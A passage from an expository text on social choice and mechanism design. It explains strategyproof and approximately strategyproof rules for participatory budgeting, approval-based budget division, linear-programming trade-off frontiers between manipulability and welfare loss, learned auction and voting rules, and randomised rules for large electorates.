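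In *participatory budgeting*, which more than 3,000 cities had used by 2019, residents help decide how to spend public money. Freeman and colleagues studied a version in which each participant submits her ideal division of the whole budget. They measure her dissatisfaction with another division by adding up the gaps between the share each project gets and the share she wanted it to get.

The mean rewards exaggeration here too. Taking a separate median for each project avoids that, but the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose that for three projects Ana wants the division (0, 0.5, 0.5), Ben wants (0.5, 0.5, 0) and Cleo wants (0.9, 0, 0.1). The medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 110% of the budget.

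Freeman and colleagues solved this with *moving phantoms*. Their rules add n + 1 phantoms to the reports for each project. All the phantoms start at 0, which makes every median 0, and then move up until the medians add up to 1. In one version, the *independent markets* mechanism, the lowest phantom stays at 0 and the phantoms remain equally spaced as the others rise. The table shows the medians of the three reports and four phantoms at three moments.

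| Gap between phantoms | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The phantoms stop at a gap of 0.2, and the projects get 40%, 40% and 20%.

Participants can influence where the phantoms stop, but they can't gain by lying. The proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where honest reports would put them. As with any median, the lie can then only push a project's share away from what the liar wants or leave it unchanged. In the second, the phantoms move until the shares add up to 1 again. This correction may help the liar, but its total size is no larger than the total of the harmful shifts, so at best it cancels them.

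Suppose Ben asks for all the money to go to project 1. The division becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which gives project 1 the share he wanted. But he also wanted half the money for project 2 and nothing for project 3, so his dissatisfaction rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

Ben would gain from the lie if he minded a gap on project 1 more than twice as much as an equal gap elsewhere. The guarantee therefore depends on people caring equally about a dollar misspent on any project. To test this, an organiser can offer participants two divisions that are equally far from their ideal. Someone whose ideal is 50–30–20 should be indifferent between 60–20–20 and 50–40–10, and a strong preference for either suggests that the guarantee may not hold.

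Some projects are useful only in fixed proportions, like a clinic's building and its staff. Economists call preferences for such projects *Leontief*. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) describes a rule for these preferences under which donors can't gain by lying or by contributing less money, even as a group.

A designer using moving phantoms still has to choose between efficiency and fairness. One moving-phantom rule minimises total dissatisfaction, but if 100 families want all the money for one school and 99 want it all for another, the first school gets everything. Another, independent markets, would split the money almost evenly but is not always efficient. Freeman and colleagues proved that no moving-phantom rule that splits money proportionally in such cases is always efficient. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024)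 later found strategyproof rules outside this family. They hoped that these might be fairer, but showed that the known limits on fairness apply to every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats all participants alike and all projects alike.

### Ticking the projects you like

Writing out an ideal budget is hard, so an organiser may prefer *approval ballots*, on which participants tick the projects they like. The theory assumes a participant's utility is the share of the money that goes to projects she likes. It also covers lotteries, with probabilities in place of money.

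Suppose Ana ticks only project a, Ben ticks a and c, Cleo ticks a and d, Dan ticks b and c, and Eve ticks b and d. The *utilitarian rule* gives all the money to the project with the most ticks. The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each participant an equal part of the budget and spends it on whichever project she ticked has the most ticks overall, splitting it between projects that tie. The *Nash product rule* picks the division of the budget that maximises the product of everyone's utilities, so it never leaves anyone with nothing, since the product would then be zero.

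| Rule | a | b | c | d | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dan and Eve get nothing |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 70% for a and 30% for b would help Ana and hurt nobody |
| Nash product | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | Participants can gain by lying |

*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with at least four projects and six participants, no strategyproof and efficient rule guarantees everyone a *positive share*, meaning that each participant likes at least one project that receives money. This holds even if a lie counts as successful only when it directs the whole budget to projects the liar likes.

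The full proof goes through 386 profiles, which the researchers found with a computer. In a 2023 talk, Brandl and colleagues gave a much shorter proof for rules that treat participants alike and projects alike. It uses the ballots above, except that Eve really likes a and b. If she reports this, projects b and c are in identical positions and must get equal shares. Dan likes only those two, so both must get some money, even though Eve doesn't like c.

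Suppose Eve ticks b and d instead. Projects c and d are then in identical positions. If both got money, moving c's share to a and d's share to b would help Ana and, judging by the ballots, hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore gives all the money to a and b, which is what Eve wanted. Under the Nash product rule, this lie raises her utility from 0.87 to 1.

*Fair mixing* (2017) compares rules for approval ballots and finds the conditional utilitarian rule and the Nash product rule especially desirable when protecting minorities matters most. Choosing between them requires some idea of how inefficient the first is and how strong an incentive the second gives people to misreport their preferences.

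### How much a lie can gain under the Nash product rule

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measured the temptation to misreport by the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a participant can multiply her utility by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. They proved that the Nash product rule has a ratio of 2, so nobody can more than double her utility by lying. The result also holds if participants report more detailed utilities, as long as these are *concave*, which roughly means that extra money for a project never becomes more valuable as the project gets more. No group can lie in a way that more than doubles the utility of every member.

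The honest outcome maximises the product of the n participants' utilities. The proof starts by taking, for any other outcome, the ratio of each participant's utility under that outcome to her utility under the honest one. The average of these ratios can't exceed 1, because otherwise shifting a little money towards the other outcome would increase the product.

The same inequality limits how much one participant can harm the others. Whatever she reports, the product of the others' utilities is at least 1/e (about 37%) of what it would be without her.

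Suppose Eve's lie more than doubled her utility. Her ratio would be above 2, so the other n − 1 ratios would add up to less than n − 2, and the others would lose more than 1/(n − 1) of their utility on average. That would reduce the product of their utilities to less than 1/e of its honest level, which is impossible.

Aziz and colleagues also proved that no rule can bring the ratio below 2 if it guarantees a fairness condition called *average fair share*. Under this condition, if the members of a group all like some project in common, their average utility must be at least the group's share of all participants.

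An example with twenty people shows how fairness creates the temptation to lie. Nine of them like only project x, and eight like y, z and w. The other three each like x and a different one of y, z and w. Fairness to the eight requires the rule to spend at least 40% of the money on y, z and w. Suppose Eve likes x and y, and the rule gives y no more than z or w. At least two-thirds of that 40% then goes to projects she doesn't like, so her utility is at most 0.73. If she leaves x off her ballot, fairness forces the rule to give 55% to x and 45% to y, and her utility is 1. She can hide her support for x without losing it because others will fund it anyway. In larger groups built the same way, an honest participant's utility can fall close to 1/2, while the same lie still raises it to 1.

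The same limit of 2 applies to every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the participants' utilities. It also applies to efficient rules with a weaker guarantee, *group fair share*, which means that for each group, a proportional part of the budget goes to projects that at least one member likes. The proof for these efficient rules assumes that the rule treats all participants alike and all projects alike, and that removing an unfunded project from the ballots doesn't change the outcome.

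A designer can bring the ratio below 2 by mixing the Nash product rule with an equal split among all projects, but this gives up most of what makes the rule attractive. With ten projects, one such mixture has a ratio between 1.2 and 1.33, but it gives the Nash product rule a weight of only 1/11.

A ratio of 2 is less impressive when converted to manipulability, the measure used so far. Doubling a utility of 1/2 adds 1/2, so the rule's manipulability approaches 1/2 in large groups, which is no better than plurality's in the five-person vote. The ratio gives a tighter limit for people who get little, since someone whose honest utility is 0.05 can gain at most another 0.05 by misreporting.

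### Rules with larger temptations

The *egalitarian rule* makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Aziz and colleagues give an example with seven voters. Two like only a, three like a and b, one likes b and c, and one likes only c. The rule splits the money equally between a and c, and everyone has a utility of 1/2. If the voter who likes b and c ticks only b, the rule gives each project a third of the money, because each is now the only project that some voter appears to like. Her utility rises to 2/3, a ratio of 4/3. The Nash product rule does only slightly better here. The same lie raises her utility from 1/3 to 3/7, a ratio of about 1.29.

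The difference is in the worst case, where the egalitarian rule's ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects. Two other rules have ratios that grow in proportion to the number of participants. Both give each participant an equal share of the budget to spend on projects she ticks. The *maximum payment rule* repeatedly picks the project with the most ticks, gives it the money of everyone who ticked it, and removes those people from the count. The *fair utilitarian rule* also starts with the most popular projects, but gradually raises the weight of participants who haven't yet spent their money.

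Under the maximum payment rule, one false tick can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that among 24 people, nine like only a, three like a and b, ten like b and c, and two like only c. Project b has the most ticks, so it receives the money of thirteen people, including the ten who also like c. That leaves c with 2/24 of the budget. If one of the two people who like only c also ticks a, then a ties with b. Suppose the tie-break favours a. Then a receives the money of the thirteen people who ticked it, and c receives the money of the ten who like b and c and of the other person who likes only c. Project c ends up with 11/24 of the budget, which multiplies the liar's utility by 5.5.

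To see how often such gains arise, Aziz and colleagues simulated approval ballots for ten projects and up to 100 participants, drawing 1,000 profiles for each group size. Depending on the simulation, participants ticked each project with 30% probability, ticked projects near them in a three-dimensional space, or ticked the top part of a ranking that resembled everyone else's. For each profile, the researchers computed the largest factor by which any one participant could multiply her utility. The table gives the average of this factor for 100 participants and, in brackets, the share of profiles in which somebody could gain.

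| Rule | Random ticks | Nearby projects | Similar rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1.12 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.11 (100%) |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 (92%) | 1.14 (75%) | 1.10 (70%) |
| Egalitarian | 1.74 (97%) | 1.74 (100%) | 1.73 (99%) |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 (99%) | 1.79 (89%) | 1.29 (90%) |

Under the Nash product rule, someone could always gain by misreporting, but usually by less than a fifth. These figures are for whichever of the 100 participants could gain the most, and that person would have to know everyone else's ballot. The fair utilitarian rule did about as well on average despite its poor guarantee, but in its worst cases a participant could typically multiply her utility by 2 to 3, compared with about 1.5 under the Nash product rule. Under the maximum payment rule, one participant could have multiplied her utility by 37.

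On this evidence, the Nash product rule is a reasonable choice if profitable lies are hard to find. A designer who can't tolerate any profitable lies can use the conditional utilitarian rule and accept some waste. That waste is limited, because by a bound that Aziz and colleagues cite, no other division can raise everyone's utility by more than a factor of order ∛n.

The simulations and the guarantees for approval ballots assume that participants equally like all the projects they tick. If Ben likes c much more than a, he may do better under the conditional utilitarian rule by ticking only c, so that his part of the budget doesn't go to the more popular a. An organiser can check this assumption by asking some participants how much they would mind if the money went to one of their ticked projects rather than another.

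### Payments

Payments could discourage lies without any of these restrictions on preferences, if participants can state what each outcome is worth to them in money. The standard method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each person for the loss her report causes the others. Suppose a stadium is worth $100 to Ana, while Ben and Cleo would each pay $30 to avoid it. The group builds it, and Ana pays $60. Claiming a higher value wouldn't change her bill, and if the stadium were worth only $50 to her, lying to get it built would leave her $10 worse off. But organisers often can't use payments. Charging for influence over a public decision may be illegal or offensive, and it gives more weight to people with more money. Refunding the money can create new reasons to lie if the refunds depend on people's reports. The method is also vulnerable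 to collusion. If Ben and Cleo each claim they would pay $200 to avoid the stadium, they block it and neither pays anything, because either claim would have blocked it alone.

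## Computing the best trade-off for a small group

An organiser who can neither narrow the question nor charge people for their influence must accept some temptation to lie, some loss of welfare, or both. For a small group, a computer can find the best compromise exactly. Mennle and Seuken showed how to do this with *linear programming*, a standard technique for minimising a quantity when the unknowns must satisfy constraints, each of which limits a weighted sum of them.

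The organiser decides what the rule should achieve and how to measure the loss when it falls short. She then sets a limit ε on what anyone may gain by lying, and the computer finds the rule with the smallest loss within that limit. Repeating this for other values of ε traces the frontier.

### Choosing the aim

The aim must give every option a score between 0 and 1 at every profile. Participants in this method submit only rankings, so the organiser can't use welfare itself as the score. One possible substitute is the share of participants who rank the option first. This is a cautious estimate of welfare, because an option's average utility is at least its share of first choices if everyone values their favourite at 1. But it gives a score of zero to a compromise like the second choice shared by the ten people in the earlier example.

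A lottery's score is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The loss at a profile is the best available score minus the lottery's score, and a rule's loss is its largest loss at any profile. An organiser who knows how likely each profile is can use the average loss instead, without changing the rest of the method.

Many other aims fit this format. If a Condorcet winner scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the loss is the chance of not choosing a Condorcet winner when there is one. If the option that a given voting rule would elect scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the loss is the chance of choosing a different option. In a 2015 talk, Mennle and Seuken gave the example of seven colleagues choosing among eight dates for a social evening. The dates that the most people could attend each scored the share of people for whom the date was good, and all other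 dates scored 0.

The method requires a lottery's score to be the average of its options' scores. It therefore can't handle aims for which a mixture of two good lotteries may be bad, such as some notions of efficiency used in assigning school places.

### Covering every possible utility

The limit ε must hold for every set of utilities that fits the liar's ranking. There are infinitely many of these, so a computer can't check them one at a time. Mennle and Seuken proved that checking a few inequalities is enough.

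Suppose Cleo ranks c over b over a. Let D₁ be the amount by which a lie raises her chance of getting c, and D₂ the amount by which it raises her chance of getting either c or b. Rearranging the formula for her gain gives

[u(c) − u(b)] · D₁ + [u(b) − u(a)] · D₂.

Neither bracket is negative, and they add up to at most 1. So if D₁ and D₂ are both at most ε, Cleo's gain is also at most ε. If D₂ is larger than ε, she gains more than ε when she values c and b at almost 1 and a at 0. If D₁ is larger than ε, she gains more than ε when she values c at 1 and the other two at almost 0.

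Two inequalities are therefore enough for three options. With m options, the condition is that for each r from 1 to m − 1, no lie raises a participant's chance of getting one of her top r options by more than ε.

In the three-way tie under plurality, Cleo's vote for b gives a D₁ of −1/3 and a D₂ of 1/3, which matches the manipulability found earlier.

### The programme

A rule is just a list of probabilities. Write f(x, P) for the probability that it chooses option x when the reported profile is P, and s(x, P) for the score of x at that profile. The computer has to find all the values of f, along with the loss d. It minimises d subject to four sets of constraints:

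1. For every profile P, every participant, every other ranking she could submit and every r, the sum of f(x, P′) − f(x, P) over her top r options in P is at most ε. Here P′ is the profile that results when she submits the other ranking.
2. For every profile P, the highest score of any option minus the sum of f(x, P) · s(x, P) over all options is at most d.
3. For every profile P, the sum of f(x, P) over all options is 1.
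4. Every f(x, P) is between 0 and 1.

The first set of constraints limits how much anyone can gain by lying. It takes each profile in turn as the truth and compares it with every profile that one person could create by lying. They make the problem hard, because any probability the computer gives to b at one profile is also available to someone who can reach that profile from another by lying. Without these constraints, the computer could pick the best option at each profile.

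The second set makes d at least as large as the loss at every profile. Minimizing d then makes it equal to the largest of these losses. The last two sets ensure that the numbers are probabilities.

With three participants and three options, each participant can submit any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles and 648 probabilities to find. The first set contains 6,480 inequalities, since each of the three participants has five possible lies at each profile and each lie requires two inequalities.

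Setting ε to 0 gives the best strategyproof rule, so the organiser can also use the programme to compute the smallest loss that full strategyproofness allows. She can add other requirements as constraints, for example by setting f(x, P) to 0 whenever everyone prefers some other option to x. If she knows that preferences are single-peaked, she can remove every profile that isn't, along with its constraints, and the smallest achievable loss will either fall or stay the same.

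Knowledge about utilities is harder to use than knowledge about rankings. Suppose the organiser is sure that nobody values their second choice at more than half of their first. The inequalities still guarantee ε-strategyproofness, but they also cover utilities that nobody has, so the computed loss may be larger than necessary.

### Mixing two rules

A hybrid of two rules, A and B, collects the reports and then applies B with probability β and A otherwise. Mennle and Seuken proved that the hybrid's manipulability and loss are each no higher than the weighted average of those of A and B.

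The reports don't affect the coin, so for any participant, profile and lie, the gain from lying under the hybrid is (1 − β) times the gain under A plus β times the gain under B. The gain under each rule is at most that rule's manipulability, so the gain under the hybrid is at most the weighted average of the two manipulabilities. Similarly, the hybrid's loss at any profile is the weighted average of the two rules' losses there, so it is at most the weighted average of their worst losses.

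The hybrid does better than the average if the two rules perform worst in different situations. An extreme example from Mennle and Seuken has one participant and two rules that depend only on whether she ranks b above c.

| | a, b, c if she ranks b above c | a, b, c if she ranks c above b | Manipulability | Loss in first-choice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
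| Rule B | 5/9, 1/9, 1/3 | 1/9, 5/9, 1/3 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Hybrid with β = 3/7 | 5/21, 9/21, 7/21 | 5/21, 9/21, 7/21 | 0 | 16/21 |

Someone whose favourite is *a* has an incentive to rank *c* above *b* under rule A and *b* above *c* under rule B. In the hybrid, these incentives cancel exactly, so her report no longer matters. The loss is also lower than under either rule alone.

The organiser must toss the coin after collecting the reports. If participants learn before reporting that the coin has selected plurality, they have as much incentive to misreport as they would under plurality alone.

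Hybrids also show that a rule can treat participants alike without doing worse, as long as the aim does not distinguish between them. Given any rule, the organiser can shuffle the participants' roles at random before applying it. The result is a hybrid of copies of the rule, all with the same manipulability and loss, so it is at least as good as the original. The same is true of shuffling the options. The computation therefore only needs to cover rules that ignore the names of participants and options, which reduces the 216 profiles to 10 kinds.

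The guarantee for hybrids depends on how one measures strategyproofness and performance. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) studies rules that assign objects, such as school places, to people. It uses a weaker form of strategyproofness in place of ε and compares assignments without putting a number on the loss. With those measures, mixing produces useful compromises only under certain conditions, and if any of these fails, the trade-off may become degenerate.

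### The shape of the frontier

Allowing more manipulability can't raise the smallest achievable loss, since every rule that met the old limit also meets the new one. By the guarantee for hybrids, an even hybrid of the best rules at ε = 0 and ε = 0.2 has a manipulability of at most 0.1 and a loss of at most the average of their losses. The best rule at ε = 0.1 therefore has a loss no greater than that average. The same argument works for any two limits, so the frontier is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

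The first increase in ε therefore reduces the loss at least as much as any later increase of the same size. If going from ε = 0 to 0.05 hardly reduces the loss, going from 0.05 to 0.1 can't reduce it by more. An organiser who finds that first reduction too small to justify the added manipulability need not consider larger values of ε.

Mennle and Seuken also proved that the frontier consists of straight pieces. At the best rule for a given ε, some of the constraints hold exactly, and solving them as equations gives the rule's probabilities. The limit ε appears in these equations only as a constant, so raising it slightly changes the probabilities, and therefore the loss, in proportion to the increase. The frontier can bend only where a different set of constraints begins to determine the rule. There are finitely many such sets, so there are finitely many bends.

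Between two neighbouring bends in the frontier, the best rules are exactly the hybrids of the best rules at those bends. An organiser can therefore describe the whole frontier with a short list of rules and random choices between neighbouring rules on the list.

Mennle and Seuken's algorithm finds the bends in the frontier by extending the lines through known points on either side of a gap until they cross, then solving the programme at the value of ε where they cross. If the frontier passes through the crossing, it bends there. If the solution falls on the line between the two nearest known points, there is no bend between them. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the gap in two and repeats the process. It needs roughly four runs of the programme for each bend, plus a few to get started. Solving the programme for evenly spaced values of ε would probably miss the bends.

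### Three participants and first choices

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want to choose whichever of three options the most people rank first. Random dictatorship does worst when exactly two of them share a favourite. It then picks the shared favourite with probability 2/3 and the third person's favourite with probability 1/3. The expected share of first choices is 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/9, compared with 6/9 for the shared favourite, so the loss is 1/9. Plurality with random tie-breaking has no loss but a manipulability of 1/3.

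| Rule | Manipulability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 1/9 |
| Even hybrid of the two | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| Plurality with random tie-breaking | 1/3 | 0 |

The frontier is the straight line through these three points, so no other rule beats the hybrids. Mennle and Seuken proved this by looking at ε = 1/6, but the argument works for any ε up to 1/3. Suppose Ana ranks a over b over c, Ben b over c over a, and Cleo c over a over b. This profile is symmetric, so a rule that ignores names must give each option probability 1/3.

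Now suppose Ana moves b to the top of her ranking. Her chance of getting a or b was 2/3 and may rise by at most ε, so c must keep a probability of at least 1/3 − ε. But at the new profile, b has two first choices and c only one, so any probability left on c adds a third of that amount to the loss. The loss is therefore at least (1/3 − ε)/3, or 1/9 − ε/3, which is the line in the table.

Mixing also reduces the number of people with a reason to lie. In the three-way tie, suppose Cleo values her second choice at u and her last at 0. If the hybrid applies plurality with probability β, voting for her second choice instead of her first gains her

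[(1 + β)u − 1]/3.

Cleo gains from lying only if u is above 1/2 under plurality, 2/3 under the even hybrid, and 0.91 under a hybrid that gives plurality a weight of only 10%. If u = 0.8, she gains 0.2 by lying under plurality, about 0.07 under the even hybrid, and nothing under the 10% hybrid.

Tolerating a small incentive to lie reduces the loss only modestly here, though. If the organiser believes that people won't bother to lie for a gain of 0.05 or less, she can give plurality a weight of 15%, which lowers the loss from 0.111 to 0.094.

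### Avoiding last choices

Small concessions buy much more if the aim is to avoid options that people rank last. An option's score is then the share of participants who *don't* rank it last. The best strategyproof rule for three people and three options is the majority vote between two random options, which has a loss of 2/9. Random dictatorship has a loss of 4/9. (The two aims thus favour opposite ends of Gibbard's 1977 classification. For first choices, the best strategyproof rule uses only components that listen to one person, and for last choices, only components that decide between two options.)

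The veto rule, which picks the option with the fewest last places and breaks ties at random, is at the other end of the frontier. It has no loss, but its manipulability is 1/2. If all three people rank a over b over c, a and b tie, and anyone who falsely ranks b last ensures that a wins.

Between these two rules, the frontier bends at ε = 1/21 and ε = 1/12. The table compares the best rules with simple hybrids of the pairwise vote and the veto rule. The last column is for a profile in which two people rank a over b over c and the third ranks c over b over a, so b is the only option nobody ranks last.

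| ε | Smallest loss | Loss of the simple hybrid | Chance of b under the best rule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 33% |
| 1/21 | 0.159 | 0.201 | 52% |
| 1/12 | 0.139 | 0.185 | 58% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Allowing a manipulability of 1/21, or just under 0.05, removes more than a quarter of the loss. Each unit of manipulability reduces the loss by 1.33 units up to the first bend in the frontier, 0.56 between the bends, and 0.33 after the second. The simple hybrids reduce it by 0.44 per unit throughout, and would need a manipulability of 0.19 to match the best rule's loss at 0.083. Of these hybrids, only the two original rules are on the frontier.

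Mennle and Seuken found the two rules at the bends by computer and could not offer a simple interpretation of them. The rules are tables of probabilities, and some entries are odd. For example, when all three people rank a over b over c, the rule for ε = 1/12 picks a with probability 7/12, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/12, so one time in twelve it chooses the option everyone ranks last. The programme permits this because only the rule's largest loss counts, and the loss here, 1/12, is smaller than the loss of 5/36 that the rule has elsewhere.

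An organiser who finds this unacceptable can forbid it, but extra requirements may increase the loss. If a strategyproof rule must always choose a unanimous favourite, the smallest possible loss doubles from 2/9 to 4/9, because random dictatorship is then the best remaining rule. Such a table would probably also be hard to explain to voters. A simple hybrid performs worse in theory, but people can understand a coin toss between two familiar rules.

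### How large a group can be

The number of profiles grows quickly. With three options, eighteen participants can submit about 10¹⁴ profiles. If the rule depends only on how many participants submitted each ranking, the number of profiles to consider falls to 33,649, and if the names of the options don't matter either, it falls to 5,638. Mennle and Seuken used such symmetries to compute frontiers for three options and up to eighteen participants.

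Adding options increases the computation much more than adding people does. With four options, there are 24 possible rankings, and eighteen participants can produce about 200 billion different counts. An organiser with a longer list could cut it to three before using the method, but choosing the shortlist is also a group decision, and participants may lie then too.

As the number of participants rose from 6 to 18, the computed frontiers for both aims became more L-shaped. On an L-shaped frontier, the loss drops steeply near ε = 0 and then stays low, so a rule with very little manipulability can also have very little loss. Mennle and Seuken conjectured that this trend continues, so that large groups could have rules that are nearly ideal in both respects. They did not prove this, and 18 participants are too few to settle it.

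Plurality would not be one of these rules, because its manipulability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the group grows from three people to five. Proofs about large groups require different rules and methods.

### When people lie anyway

The programme calculates losses as if every report were true. When ε is positive, people may still gain by misreporting, so the organiser can expect the calculated loss only if they report truthfully anyway.

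This hardly matters when there are three participants and the aim is to give as many of them as possible their first choice. Under hybrids of random dictatorship and plurality, a participant can gain by lying only when all three favourites differ, and every option then has the same share of first choices. The lie therefore doesn't reduce the number of participants who get their first choice, although it may still change people's actual welfare.

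Lies can do real damage when the aim is to avoid last choices. Suppose again that all three people rank a over b over c and the organiser uses the veto rule. If one or two of them falsely rank b last, a wins, which is everyone's first choice. But if all three do this, b gets three last places while a and c get none. They tie, so c wins half the time even though it is everyone's last choice and the rule's calculated loss is zero.

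A small ε does not rule this out either, because it limits only what each person can gain by lying, not the harm that several liars can do together. The simple hybrid that applies the veto rule with probability 1/6 and otherwise holds a random pairwise vote is an example. Nobody can gain more than 1/12 by lying, and the loss is 0.185 if everyone reports truthfully. If all three people tell the lie just described, c wins with probability 13/36, and the true loss rises to 0.36.

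### Rules that a neural network learns

When a problem is too large for linear programming, researchers can train a neural network to act as the rule. This approach started with auctions. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) identifies RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues published in 2019, as the first model to use neural networks to approximate the best possible auction. RegretNet has two networks that both take the bids as input. One determines who gets what, and the other what each bidder pays.

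A bidder's *regret* is the most she could have gained by bidding differently while the other bids stayed the same. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a rule's manipulability is the largest regret any participant can have at any profile. RegretNet is trained to raise the seller's expected revenue while keeping regret close to zero. Training requires example bidders but no formula for how valuations are distributed.

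Researchers can use the same idea to trace a rough frontier by training several networks, each with a different penalty on regret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned rules, describes trading off resistance to manipulation against welfare by including both in the training objective.

A curve produced like this can be wrong in two directions. Training may settle on a mediocre rule when a better one exists with the same regret. Or the search for profitable lies may miss the best lie, so the rule is more manipulable than it seems. Training also usually penalises average regret over sampled profiles, and a low average can hide a large gain from lying at a rare profile. *MIRT* (2026), an October paper on auctions, identifies RegretNet's core limitation as strategyproofness that is only approximate and may be hard to measure.

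However, some results are encouraging. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) used RegretNet as a baseline for a different method. All the RegretNet auctions it reported passed verification as fully strategyproof, and they outperformed two classic auction designs on 8 of 12 deliberately difficult distributions of valuations. But the paper suggests that with three or more bidders, RegretNet may need far more training than the 20,000 steps it received.

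Later work has changed both the training and the networks. ALGnet, one of the successors that *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* lists, turns training into a game between an auctioneer and an opponent who looks for profitable lies. Other researchers designed networks whose structure ensures that they treat bidders alike, or extended an approach in which the network learns a menu for each bidder. A bidder has no reason to lie if her bid can't affect her menu and she always gets her favourite item on it.

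*MIRT* describes another way to make an auction exactly strategyproof. Before seeing any bids, the designer fixes a limited list of outcomes. The auction then picks the outcome on the list with the highest total value and charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. A poor choice of list lowers welfare but doesn't let anyone gain by lying. By contrast, an auction that considers every outcome but finds only an approximately best one is generally not strategyproof.

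This depends on payments, which most group decisions can't use. For voting, *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) describes earlier neural networks that learned to imitate welfare-maximising rules, treated voters alike and handled different numbers of voters. It proposes a new design for elections in which the number of candidates varies and some voters are adversarial. It also cites evidence that neural networks can learn to manipulate existing voting rules effectively, even with limited information, so machine learning may also help voters who misreport.

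*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to learned rules. With three or more possible winners, a deterministic, non-dictatorial learned rule has a manipulability of 1. Finding few profitable lies in tests shows only that such lies are rare among the profiles tested.

A hybrid can supply the missing guarantee. No rule has a manipulability above 1, so if the organiser follows the network with probability 0.1 and uses random dictatorship otherwise, no lie can gain anyone more than 0.1, however the network behaves. But when the network's choices are better than random dictatorship's, the group gets only a tenth of the benefit.

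## Randomised rules for large groups

Mennle and Seuken's exact computations stopped at eighteen participants. A town of 10,000 needs a rule simple enough to write down as a formula. A large group also makes such a rule easier to design, because the rule can give each report very little influence and still follow what most people want.

Plurality's manipulability stays at 1/2 however many people vote, because a near tie is always possible. Under the lotteries in this section, each ballot can shift the odds, but only slightly.

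### Smoothing a familiar rule

In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) showed how to turn any deterministic rule into such a lottery. They define an option's distance from winning as the number of ballots that would have to change for the rule to choose it, so the winner is at distance 0. A lottery is a *δ-approximation* of the rule if it never picks an option at a distance greater than δ. They justify this standard by pointing out that real elections lose and miscount votes, so an option a few ballots from winning might have won anyway.

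An option at distance d gets a weight of 1 − ξd, or 0 if that is negative, where ξ is a small number. The lottery picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. A participant who changes her ballot changes each distance by at most 1, and so each weight by at most ξ. The winner's weight is 1, so the weights add up to at least 1 and no probability can change much. With k options, setting ξ to ε/[k(k + 1 + ε)] limits the change in each probability to ε/k, so nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting.

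With three options, the lottery never picks one that would need more than about 12/ε changed ballots to win. At ε = 0.001, that is 12,000 ballots. Under plurality, one changed ballot can narrow a lead by two votes, so in an election with 100 million voters, the leader is certain to win if it is about 24,000 votes ahead, or 0.024% of the total. In a town of 10,000, the same ε would guarantee nothing, since 12,000 is more than the number of ballots. The guarantee is useful only if ε is large compared with 1/n, where n is the number of participants.

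This bears out Mennle and Seuken's conjecture about large groups, at least for the two aims they computed. For any fixed ε above 0, the distance of 12/ε approaches zero as a share of the ballots as the group grows, and the loss in first or last choices therefore approaches zero too.

Birrell and Pass also tried to prove that no rule can do much better. They claimed that when ε is below 1/(nk³), every ε-strategyproof lottery is a mixture of the unilateral and duple rules in Gibbard's 1977 theorem. Their proof considers only evenly spaced utilities. The claim is too strong, because a rule that follows a fixed dictator but switches to plurality with probability ε is ε-strategyproof for any ε and is not such a mixture.

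A simpler argument limits how strategyproof a lottery can be if it usually follows plurality. Suppose the lottery always elects the plurality winner when its lead is at least L votes. Candidate a starts L votes ahead of b, and then 2L participants who rank c over b over a switch their votes from c to b, one at a time. Afterwards b leads a by L, so the chance that b or c wins rises from 0 to 1. At least one switch must raise that chance by 1/(2L) or more. A participant who likes b almost as much as c gains nearly that much by making that switch.

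The lead that guarantees victory must therefore be at least 1/(2ε), compared with about 24/ε under Birrell and Pass's lottery. At ε = 0.001, these are 500 and 24,000 votes. A better lottery may exist, but the required lead will still grow in proportion to 1/ε.

### The exponential mechanism

A second construction came from research on privacy. *Differential privacy* adds randomness to published statistics about people to prevent readers from working out any one person's data. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, describes it as a limit on the harm people face from having their data used. A voting rule is η-differentially private if changing one ballot never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^η, which is about 1 + η for small η.

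Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, credits McSherry and Talwar with a way to choose from a list of options under this constraint. Their *exponential mechanism* gives each option a score and picks it with probability proportional to an exponential function of the score. If the score is the number of participants who approve of the option, the weight is

exp(η × approvals / 2).

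Changing one ballot changes each count by at most 1, so it multiplies or divides each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, by at most e^(η/2). An option's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it can grow by a factor of at most e^η.

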